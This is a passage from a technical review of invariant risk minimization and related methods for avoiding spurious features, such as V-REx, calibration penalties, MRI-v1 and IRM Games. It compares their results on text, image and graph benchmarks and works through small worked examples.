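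Their alternative is to test in many environments and report both the average accuracy and how much it varies. This would expose the reversed-colour classifier, but not the predictor f₁ from the two-bit example, whose accuracy is the same in every environment.

### Known shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares IRMv1 with ERM on text, with shortcuts (its term for spurious features) that arise in different ways. Both methods use the same frozen language model, DistilBERT, which turns each text into 768 numbers. Training adjusts only a linear classifier on top, so they differ only in their objective. Each run lasts 25,000 steps with batches of 256 texts, and the results are averages over three runs.

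The three tasks are to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. The datasets each contain about 88,000 to 128,000 texts. The training texts, 80% of the total, are split equally between two environments. All classes are equally common. This matters for the film task, where the genre shapes the text, because if one genre became more common, the best prediction for a given text would also change.

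The study creates a shortcut in three ways:

- **Label-generated.** A neutral word that depends on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", appears before common words like "the" and "of". It matches the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test environment. The study also flips 20% of the training labels, so that the real content does not dominate.
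- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test environment.
- **Selection bias.** The study inserts nothing, but chooses texts so that an existing property matches the label in 70% and 90% of cases. For book reviews the property is the star rating, and for the other tasks it is the length of the text. The test set contains only mismatches.

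The table gives accuracy on new texts from the training environments and in the test environment.

| Shortcut and task | Training environments: ERM (%) | Training environments: IRMv1 (%) | Test: ERM (%) | Test: IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
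| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine cases, IRMv1 is more accurate than ERM in the test environment, by 7 to 58 points, and less accurate in the training environments, by 2 to 12. Choosing between the methods by accuracy in the training environments would therefore select ERM every time.

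The study chose λ = 100 by comparing test-environment accuracy at four values from 50 to 125, which is the same flaw as in the 2019 experiment. This probably did not create the main effect, because for the label-generated shortcut with 20% label noise, IRMv1 beats ERM by at least 35 points at all four values, and its own accuracy varies by about four to six points. But someone without test data would have had no obvious reason to search that range.

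The confounding results are less certain. In the paper's comparison of λ values, ERM beats every version of IRMv1 on the confounding task, for all three datasets and all four levels of label noise. This contradicts both the main results and the paper's statement that every version of IRMv1 beat ERM. The confounding rows may come from an environment where the shortcut still worked, since ERM's accuracies in those rows are close to those in the training environments.

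When the study varied the difference in shortcut strength between the training environments while keeping the average fixed, even a small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. (For confounding, the stated range of differences would make one of the error rates negative, so part of that curve is hard to interpret.)

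### Gender and actors' names

The same study includes two tests where the shortcuts are less artificial. One uses Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with the person's profession and gender. Each task pairs a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women. The study resamples the biographies so that gender matches the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, everyone belongs to the minority gender of their profession.

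Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1, and IRMv1 was better on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 reached 47.1%, which was far above ERM's 8.4% but slightly worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

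Gender is a real feature of these texts, but the vocabulary of a profession predicts the label very well, so the study flipped 25% of the training labels to make models more likely to rely on gender. In an additional task with six professions, ERM reached 70.6% after the link with gender reversed, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed gender. This was a single run, but it suggests that ERM is less vulnerable when the real signal is strong.

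The other test, ActorCorr, uses film reviews, with an actor's name inserted into 5% of the training texts. Morgan Freeman's name is paired with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. This pairing holds for 100% of the inserted names in one training environment and 85% in the other. The language model may already associate these names with certain kinds of film. The table shows the results as λ increases. The overall test score combines unchanged reviews with those containing a helpful or misleading name.

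| | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 10 | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall test accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 74.5 | 70.4 |
| Points lost to a misleading name, negative reviews | 22.1 | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| Points lost to a misleading name, positive reviews | 15.1 | 11.4 | −5.1 |

At λ = 100, the classifier did better on positive reviews that contained Adam Sandler's name than on those that did not. The penalty had reversed the shortcut's effect for these reviews instead of removing it. Averaging the two kinds of review gives a loss of only 4.9 points, which hides the remaining dependence.

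Overall accuracy also doesn't show IRMv1's benefit on reviews with a misleading name, where it scored 67.1% at λ = 100 and ERM scored 57.4%. ERM made up for this on reviews with a helpful name, scoring 87.0% against IRMv1's 72.6%. Which method is better therefore depends on how often the names will mislead. The best λ also depends on how common the shortcut is. With λ = 50, IRMv1's overall accuracy was about one point higher than ERM's when 25% of training reviews contained a name, but slightly lower when 5% did.

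### Images with known backgrounds and attributes

In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compare a new method with baselines that include IRMv1. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on four datasets with known spurious features. In Waterbirds, the background partly predicts the type of bird, and in CelebA, gender partly predicts hair colour. Spawrious has AI-generated pictures of dogs, with each breed shown against new backgrounds at test time. The "worst group" in the table is the combination of label and spurious feature on which a method is least accurate.

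| Dataset | Average: ERM (%) | Average: IRMv1 (%) | Worst group: ERM (%) | Worst group: IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 65.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 89.2 | 23.7 | 84.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 91.2 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 | 64.7 | 54.9 | 35.2 |

IRMv1 has better worst-group accuracy than ERM on every dataset except the hard version of Spawrious, where it is almost 20 points behind. But the methods differed in sampling as well as in the penalty. ERM drew its training examples at random, while IRMv1 drew equally from each environment. On Waterbirds, five other methods that also balanced their sampling, either by environment or by group, had worst-group accuracies between 84.7% and 86.0%. Their objectives are very different from IRMv1's, so balanced sampling may explain much of IRMv1's lead over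 ERM. Separating the two effects would require running ERM with the same sampling as IRMv1.

Medina and colleagues also used average and worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. This is reasonable when the spurious feature is known, but it requires a label for that feature on every validation example, whereas IRM was meant to need only environment labels.

### Why the results differ

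IRMv1's largest gains over ERM come from experiments where researchers know the spurious feature, vary the strength of its link with the label between training environments, and then reverse or remove that link when testing. The results on natural datasets are much weaker, partly because the two kinds of test differ in several ways.

The text study measured the effect of label noise using the label-generated shortcut. The next table gives test accuracy for ERM and for IRMv1 at λ = 100.

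| Training labels flipped (%) | AG News: ERM and IRMv1 (%) | Amazon: ERM and IRMv1 (%) | IMDB: ERM and IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7 and 73.3 | 41.2 and 67.6 | 51.6 and 68.5 |
| 10 | 64.5 and 78.2 | 24.8 and 67.1 | 35.0 and 71.6 |
| 20 | 41.0 and 80.2 | 11.2 and 67.2 | 14.9 and 73.3 |
| 25 | 30.9 and 80.5 | 6.1 and 67.2 | 7.5 and 73.8 |

Label noise makes the real content less useful for predicting the training labels, so ERM relies more on the shortcut. With clean labels, ERM was seven points better than IRMv1 on AG News, where the topic is usually clear from the text. IRMv1's own accuracy rose with noise on two of the three tasks. This is consistent with the two-bit theory, in which linear IRM's misleading solutions appear when the stable feature is very reliable, but optimisation difficulties could produce the same pattern. In either case, experiments that add 20% or 25% label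 noise, as the original Colored MNIST did, test IRMv1 under favourable conditions.

The number of training environments also matters. In the Gaussian model, the number IRM needs grows with the number of spurious features. An artificial task with one spurious feature may need only two. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four environments each, which leaves three for training. That may be far too few, because photographs from different sources can differ in lighting, style, background and much else.

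Pretrained features help ERM by making the real signal easier to use, but whether they help IRMv1 depends on how much of the network continues to train. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a linear classifier on 768 fixed features cannot memorise the noisy labels of 70,000 or more texts, so memorisation cannot make the penalty vanish. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 has enough capacity to fit its training set and bring the penalty close to zero while still using the background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* leaves fully fine-tuned language models to future work, and its results may not carry over to them.

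## Methods that try to close the gap

Most proposed repairs replace IRMv1's penalty with a different condition or add a second condition to it. Others keep IRM's constraint and change how training searches for a solution. The main two-bit example, with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, is a convenient test for all of them. Linear IRM returns f₁, about 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂, when it should return 0.8x₁. (Bayesian and Sparse IRM address memorisation and keep the linear check's weakness.)

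### Penalising miscalibration

Wald and colleagues train for calibration in every environment. Their penalty is easiest to understand next to IRMv1's. For squared loss and n examples from one environment, IRMv1's penalty is a sum over pairs of examples:

(1/n²)·Σᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)·k(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)), with k(s, t) = s·t.

With this k, the sum is the square of one weighted average, so errors at different outputs can cancel. A universal kernel, such as one that is close to 1 for similar outputs and falls smoothly towards 0 for distant ones, prevents this. With unlimited data, the sum is then zero only if the average error is zero at every output. CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) adds one such penalty per environment to the ordinary training loss.

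This excludes f₁ in the two-bit example and leaves 0.8x₁ as the calibrated predictor with the lowest training loss.

CLOvE's formula is slightly weaker than this. It compares the classifier's confidence, the larger of its two class probabilities, with how often its predictions are right. Suppose the classifier outputs a probability of 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the label is 1 for 85% of the first group and 5% of the second. Confidence is always 0.9 and 90% of the predictions are right, so the penalty is zero even though neither output is calibrated. Applying the kernel to the outputs instead of the confidence would avoid this.

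Estimating calibration takes little data in the two-bit example, where about 240 examples at β = 0.25 are enough for f₁'s largest error to reach two standard errors. But a neural network rarely gives two inputs exactly the same output, so the method has to pool nearby outputs with a kernel that compares every pair of examples. An environment of 25,000 images has 625 million ordered pairs, so Wald and colleagues used batches of 512 examples per environment, which have about 262,000 pairs.

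Calibration also needs varied environments. Wald and colleagues study a Gaussian model in which each environment can have its own covariance matrix. They prove that a linear classifier ignores the spurious features if it is calibrated in every environment, the environments are in general position, and there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features.

Adjusting the outputs of a trained model takes less computation. "Robust calibration" fits one increasing function to the outputs to minimise the squared error in the worst training environment. It would change the output magnitudes of f₁ from 0.956 and 0.294 to 0.929 and 0.5, the average labels in the harder environment (β = 0.25). The risk at β = 0.9 would fall from 0.382 to 0.280, but the predictor would still use the colour.

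Calibration can also help with model selection. Among 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST, average calibration error in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for IRMv1's penalty. The network with the best validation accuracy in the training environments scored 11% in the test environment. Choosing the network with the lowest calibration error among those above an accuracy threshold gave 65%, but only when the threshold was below 75%, the accuracy of the best invariant predictor. Someone who didn't know that accuracy would have to guess how much training accuracy to give up.

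Wald and colleagues used CLOvE to retrain the top layers of trained models on two WILDS datasets. The task in FMoW is to identify the type of land use in satellite images, and the task in Camelyon17 is to detect whether tissue from a new hospital contains a tumour. The table gives test accuracy, which for FMoW is the accuracy in the region with the lowest accuracy.

| Original training | FMoW: original (%) | FMoW: with CLOvE (%) | Camelyon17: original (%) | Camelyon17: with CLOvE (%) |
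|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.6 | 44.2 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| IRM | 31.3 | 42.2 | 70.9 | 74.0 |

These are large gains for natural data, but CLOvE also used validation data that the original models had not trained on. For FMoW, the original training images date from 2002 to 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2016 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, so some of the gain may come from training on more recent images. Retraining the same layers on the same data with ERM would separate the effect of CLOvE from that of the additional data.

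CLOvE also did well on coloured digits when colour was the stable feature. When the digit was the stable feature and the labels had 5% noise, the network's error rate in recognising digits was about as high as the noise rate, and CLOvE had difficulty finding the invariant predictor.

### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reason that if a predictor's risk changes between training environments, a larger shift in the same direction could make it much worse. Their main version, V-REx, solves

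minimise Σₑ R^e(f) + η·Var(R^e(f)),

where the variance is taken over the training environments and η sets its weight.

The predictor f₁ has risks of 0.151 and 0.167 in the two environments, so V-REx excludes it as η goes to infinity. The predictor 0.8x₁ has a risk of 0.18 in both, and V-REx selects it over every other predictor with equal risks. This is because the risk of a fixed predictor is linear in β, so a predictor with equal risks at two values of β has the same risk at every β, including β = 0.5. At β = 0.5 the colour carries no information, so no predictor has a lower risk than 0.8x₁. The argument works for every α and does not require the predictor to be odd.

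Solving for the best odd predictor at several values of η gives the following results. The variance of the two risks is the square of half their difference.

| η | Weight on x₂ | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.195 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.182 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.180 |

Strengthening IRMv1's penalty had the opposite effect in this example. V-REx's penalty is also easier to estimate here. With 25,000 examples per environment, the difference between the ERM predictor's two risks is about three standard errors, whereas the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is less than one standard error.

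V-REx can also do better than exact IRM in the three-valued example, where exact IRM chose 0.3x₂ over 0.3x₁. V-REx excludes 0.3x₂ because its risk changes with θ. A fixed predictor's risk is a polynomial in θ of degree at most three, so if it is the same in four environments, it is the same across the whole family. With four environments, V-REx's solution therefore has a constant risk of at most 0.47, the risk of 0.3x₁. Exact IRM's choice has a worst-case risk of 0.5.

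Equal risks are the wrong target when the label is noisier in some environments than in others. In Example 1, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the risk of the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

½[σ²·((a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²) + b²].

This is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a = 0 and b = 1. V-REx therefore predicts Y from its effect, X₂, alone, and has infinite out-of-distribution risk. It excludes the causal rule because that rule's risks, 5 and 10, are unequal. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for the case where only the noise in Y changes. In their simulations with such noise and directly observed causes and effects, the mean squared error of the weights on the non-causal variables was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the label's variance from each risk did not solve the problem.

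The positive theorem therefore assumes that the noise is the same for every input, that the model observes all the causes of Y, and that the environments come from interventions on the inputs. For linear models, equal risks then identify the causal weights if there are at least three different interventions on each input. The proof shows that the wrong weights could equalise the risks only if the intervention values were roots of a quadratic equation, which has at most two.

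On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and IRM 66.9%, both with settings tuned on the test environment. Krueger and colleagues also varied how often certain digits or shades of colour occurred in each environment. In the hardest versions, IRM did not exceed 50% accuracy with any of 340 random settings, while V-REx exceeded 50% in 2% to 24% of trials. With settings selected by training-environment validation, V-REx's accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's on each of four DomainBed datasets.

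V-REx is now sometimes used in place of IRMv1. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat viewing a product, putting it in a cart and buying it as three environments for a recommendation system, and penalise the variance of the losses across them. They describe views as much noisier evidence of a user's preferences than purchases are. If so, even a perfect model would have unequal losses, and the penalty could push it away from the right answer.

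### Conditioning on the label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* traces IRMv1's failure to the way IRM compares environments. Exact IRM requires E[Y | f] = f in each environment, and these conditional averages match across environments only because f is the same function everywhere. Restricting the classifier to linear functions replaces this requirement with E[fY] = E[f²], and both sides of that equation can change between environments while remaining equal.

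The paper proposes reversing the conditioning, so that E[f(X) | Y] has to be the same in every environment. Its practical algorithm, MRI-v1, requires only that E[fY] be the same. (MRI stands for "Mirror Reflected IRM".) For f₁, the average output among inputs with Y = 1 is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, so both versions exclude it. For a general odd predictor,

E[fY] = 0.8w₁ + (1 − 2β)w₂,

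which is the same at two values of β only if w₂ = 0. Minimising the risk then gives 0.8x₁. This constraint is linear in the weights, so with squared loss the problem has a single minimum, unlike linear IRM's.

The paper also considers comparing environments directly, by requiring E[f² − fY] to be equal across environments instead of zero in each. This weaker condition is not enough by itself. In the two-bit example, it admits 0.625x₁ + 0.275x₂, which has even lower training risk than f₁.

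For linear predictors, the only solution to MRI-v1 gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if there are more training environments than spurious features and the averages of each spurious feature times the label vary in enough directions across environments. The features do not have to be Gaussian. In the earlier Gaussian example where IRM favoured 1.207z_c + 0.5z_s, the average of z_s times the label is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, so two environments are enough for MRI-v1.

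The guarantee requires the distributions of the label and the stable features to be the same in every environment. These distributions often differ when the stable features cause the label. MRI-v1 can then discard a stable feature, just as matching distributions within classes can discard a cow's coat colour. In Example 1, E[X₁Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and MRI-v1 returns the zero predictor.

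The paper's experiments include a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. The colour matches the label in 100% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test time. In the table, the "augmented Lagrangian" versions add a term for each constraint that keeps growing while the constraint is violated. This can enforce a constraint closely without a very large penalty weight.

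| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90 |
| ERM on data with uninformative colour | 0.24 | 94 |

With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 ended up at the zero predictor. The augmented Lagrangian corrected its accuracy but left its loss much higher than MRI-v1's. In the two-bit theory, f₁ also combines good accuracy with high loss.

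The evidence for MRI-v1 is weaker on natural images. In two-class versions of VLCS and Terra Incognita, it was less accurate than ERM (71% against 75% on VLCS, and 36% against 39% on Terra Incognita), though its test loss was lower (0.64 against 0.92 on VLCS, and 1.30 against 1.52 on Terra Incognita).

### Combining IRMv1 with V-REx

*Pareto IRM*, or PAIR, treats the training risk and the penalties as separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on one. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal when the objectives are the risk and IRMv1's penalty. In the main two-bit example, f₁ and 0.8x₁ both have a penalty of zero, but f₁ has the lower risk in both training environments, so no choice of λ, schedule or optimiser can make 0.8x₁ the better solution.

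Adding the variance of the risks as a third objective changes this, because that variance is zero for 0.8x₁ but not for f₁. The paper calls the combination IRMX and states that it admits the same predictors as exact IRM for every α between 0 and 1. This is true of odd predictors, for which passing both checks requires w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0 and w₂(aw₁ − 1) = 0, where a = 1 − 2α. Both equations hold only if w₂ = 0.

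Other predictors can pass both checks and still use the colour. One outputs 0.8x₁ when x₂ = 1 and 0 when x₂ = −1. Its risk is 0.34 in every environment, which is higher than the risk of 0.8x₁, so it would never be selected over 0.8x₁. The combination therefore fixes the two-bit failure, although V-REx alone also fixes it when its weight is large enough.

The two penalties conflict in Example 1. The next table compares the solutions among linear predictors when each constraint holds exactly.

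| Constraint | Main two-bit example | Risk at β = 0.9 | Example 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM | f₁ | 0.382 | predict X₁ |
| Calibration of the average label | 0.8x₁ | 0.180 | predict X₁ |
| Equal risks (V-REx) | 0.8x₁ | 0.180 | predict X₂ |
| Equal E[fY] (MRI-v1) | 0.8x₁ | 0.180 | always predict 0 |
| Linear IRM and equal risks (IRMX) | 0.8x₁ | 0.180 | no solution |

Of the five methods, only calibration succeeds in both cases, because for squared loss it is the same constraint as exact IRM. The others replace that constraint with assumptions about what stays the same between environments. None of the five prevents memorisation, because a network that fits every training label of −1 or 1 meets all their conditions on the training sample.

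PAIR's optimiser adjusts the weights of the objectives during training. This is meant to reach Pareto optimal solutions that a fixed weighted sum can miss when the set of achievable trade-offs is not convex. But ERM's solution is also Pareto optimal, so a user still has to choose how much extra training risk to accept. The paper reports high performance on six WILDS datasets. It also proposes a selection rule that accounts for the trade-off, which improved the selected models on three DomainBed datasets by up to 10%.

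### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps IRM's original constraint and allows nonlinear classifiers. Each training environment has its own classifier on a shared representation, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot lower its environment's risk.

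The equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose there are m environments and some classifier w′ would do better than the current average in one of them. That environment can switch its own classifier to m·w′ minus the sum of the others, which makes the average equal to w′. So at an equilibrium, the average must be optimal in every environment. If the classifiers can be any functions, this is the constraint of exact IRM, so f₁ is not an equilibrium.

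The method may not reach an equilibrium, and one may not even exist. One version, F-IRM, fixes the representation as the whole input. In the two-bit example, an equilibrium then requires one function of digit and colour that is optimal in both environments, and no such function exists. If each update is an exact best response, the average classifier alternates between the environments' separate best predictors. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the average switches between 0.385 and 0.5, while the two individual classifiers move apart by 0.23 each per round and never settle.

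Real networks behaved similarly. On a coloured version of Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly did not. Training was stopped in a low-accuracy phase, using a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy curve. The final model's reduced reliance on colour was therefore partly due to the stopping rule, not just the constraint.

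The other version, V-IRM, also learns the representation. The table compares test accuracies over ten runs.

| Dataset | F-IRM (%) | V-IRM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |

The games gave more consistent results than IRMv1, but higher average accuracy on only one of these two datasets.

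### An information bottleneck

IRM's constraint has no effect when features are fully informative. For this case, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) add a limit on how much information the representation retains.

In the earlier example, the label equals x_inv, and x_spu agrees with it most of the time. A classifier based on x_inv + 0.5x_spu and one based on x_inv alone both make no training errors, but the first one's score takes four values and the second one's takes only two. If x_inv is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x_spu agrees with it 80% of the time, the scores have entropies of 1.72 bits and 1 bit, so preferring the lower entropy removes x_spu. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a constraint of this kind, combined with invariance, corrects key failures in the fully informative case and keeps IRM's successes in the other.

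The usual implementation, IB-IRM, adds γ times the variance of the network's output to IRMv1's objective. This does not close the linear gap. In the two-bit example, an odd predictor that passes the linear check has variance 1 − 2R, where R is its risk. Its objective in each environment is therefore

R + γ(1 − 2R) = γ + (1 − 2γ)R.

The best choice is still f₁ when γ is below ½, but it is the zero predictor when γ is above ½, because the objective then favors high risk. The penalty does not single out 0.8x₁ at any value of γ.

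*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* nevertheless reports experiments that favour IB-IRM, whose calibration error varies less between environments than that of IRMv1, PAIR, IRM Games or Bayesian IRM. Of these five methods, only IRM Games drops the linear classifier. Comparing calibration errors does detect f₁, whose expected calibration error is 0.015 in one environment and 0.040 in the other. But equal errors do not prove invariance, since a model could be overconfident by 0.1 in one environment and underconfident by 0.1 in the next. Penalising the variance of the output also discourages extreme predictions, which may even out calibration errors without removing the spurious feature.

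### Total variation and unlabelled data

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) interpret IRMv1's penalty as a measure of how much the risk varies as the classifier changes. They replace the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient, an idea from image processing, where the absolute version preserves sharp edges better. The new penalty also allows a wider class of loss functions and feature extractors. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes this objective and a version for data without environment labels, which searches for the division into environments that maximizes the penalty.

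Neither change closes the linear gap if the classifier remains a scalar fixed at 1. An absolute value is zero exactly when its square is zero, so f₁ still passes. Searching for the worst division into two-bit environments would not rule out f₁ either if those environments differ only in β, because its gradient is zero at every β.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) drops the labels and requires the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Its linear method, PICA, looks for directions in which the data vary a lot but have the same variance in each environment. A second method, VIAE, trains a neural network to separate what the environments share from what is specific to each. In a test on images of digits with a white square in one corner, where the corner depended on the environment, VIAE could generate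 images of the same digit with the square in different corners.

Without labels, the requirement cannot distinguish the digit from the colour in the two-bit problem. Each is 1 or −1 with equal probability in every environment, so either one alone satisfies the requirement. PICA would return neither, because its algorithm keeps only directions that the difference between the two covariance matrices maps to zero. This is stricter than requiring equal variance. Here the difference has zeros on the diagonal and 0.08 off it, so no direction qualifies.

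Other work avoids IRM. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, classify graphs such as molecules without using environment labels, by looking for the part of each graph whose distribution changes least. They found that the network's internal activations shrink as test graphs become less like the training graphs, so they use the size of the activations as a guide. The method assumes that causal parts vary less than the rest, which would exclude X₁ in Example 1, a cause whose variance doubles between the environments.
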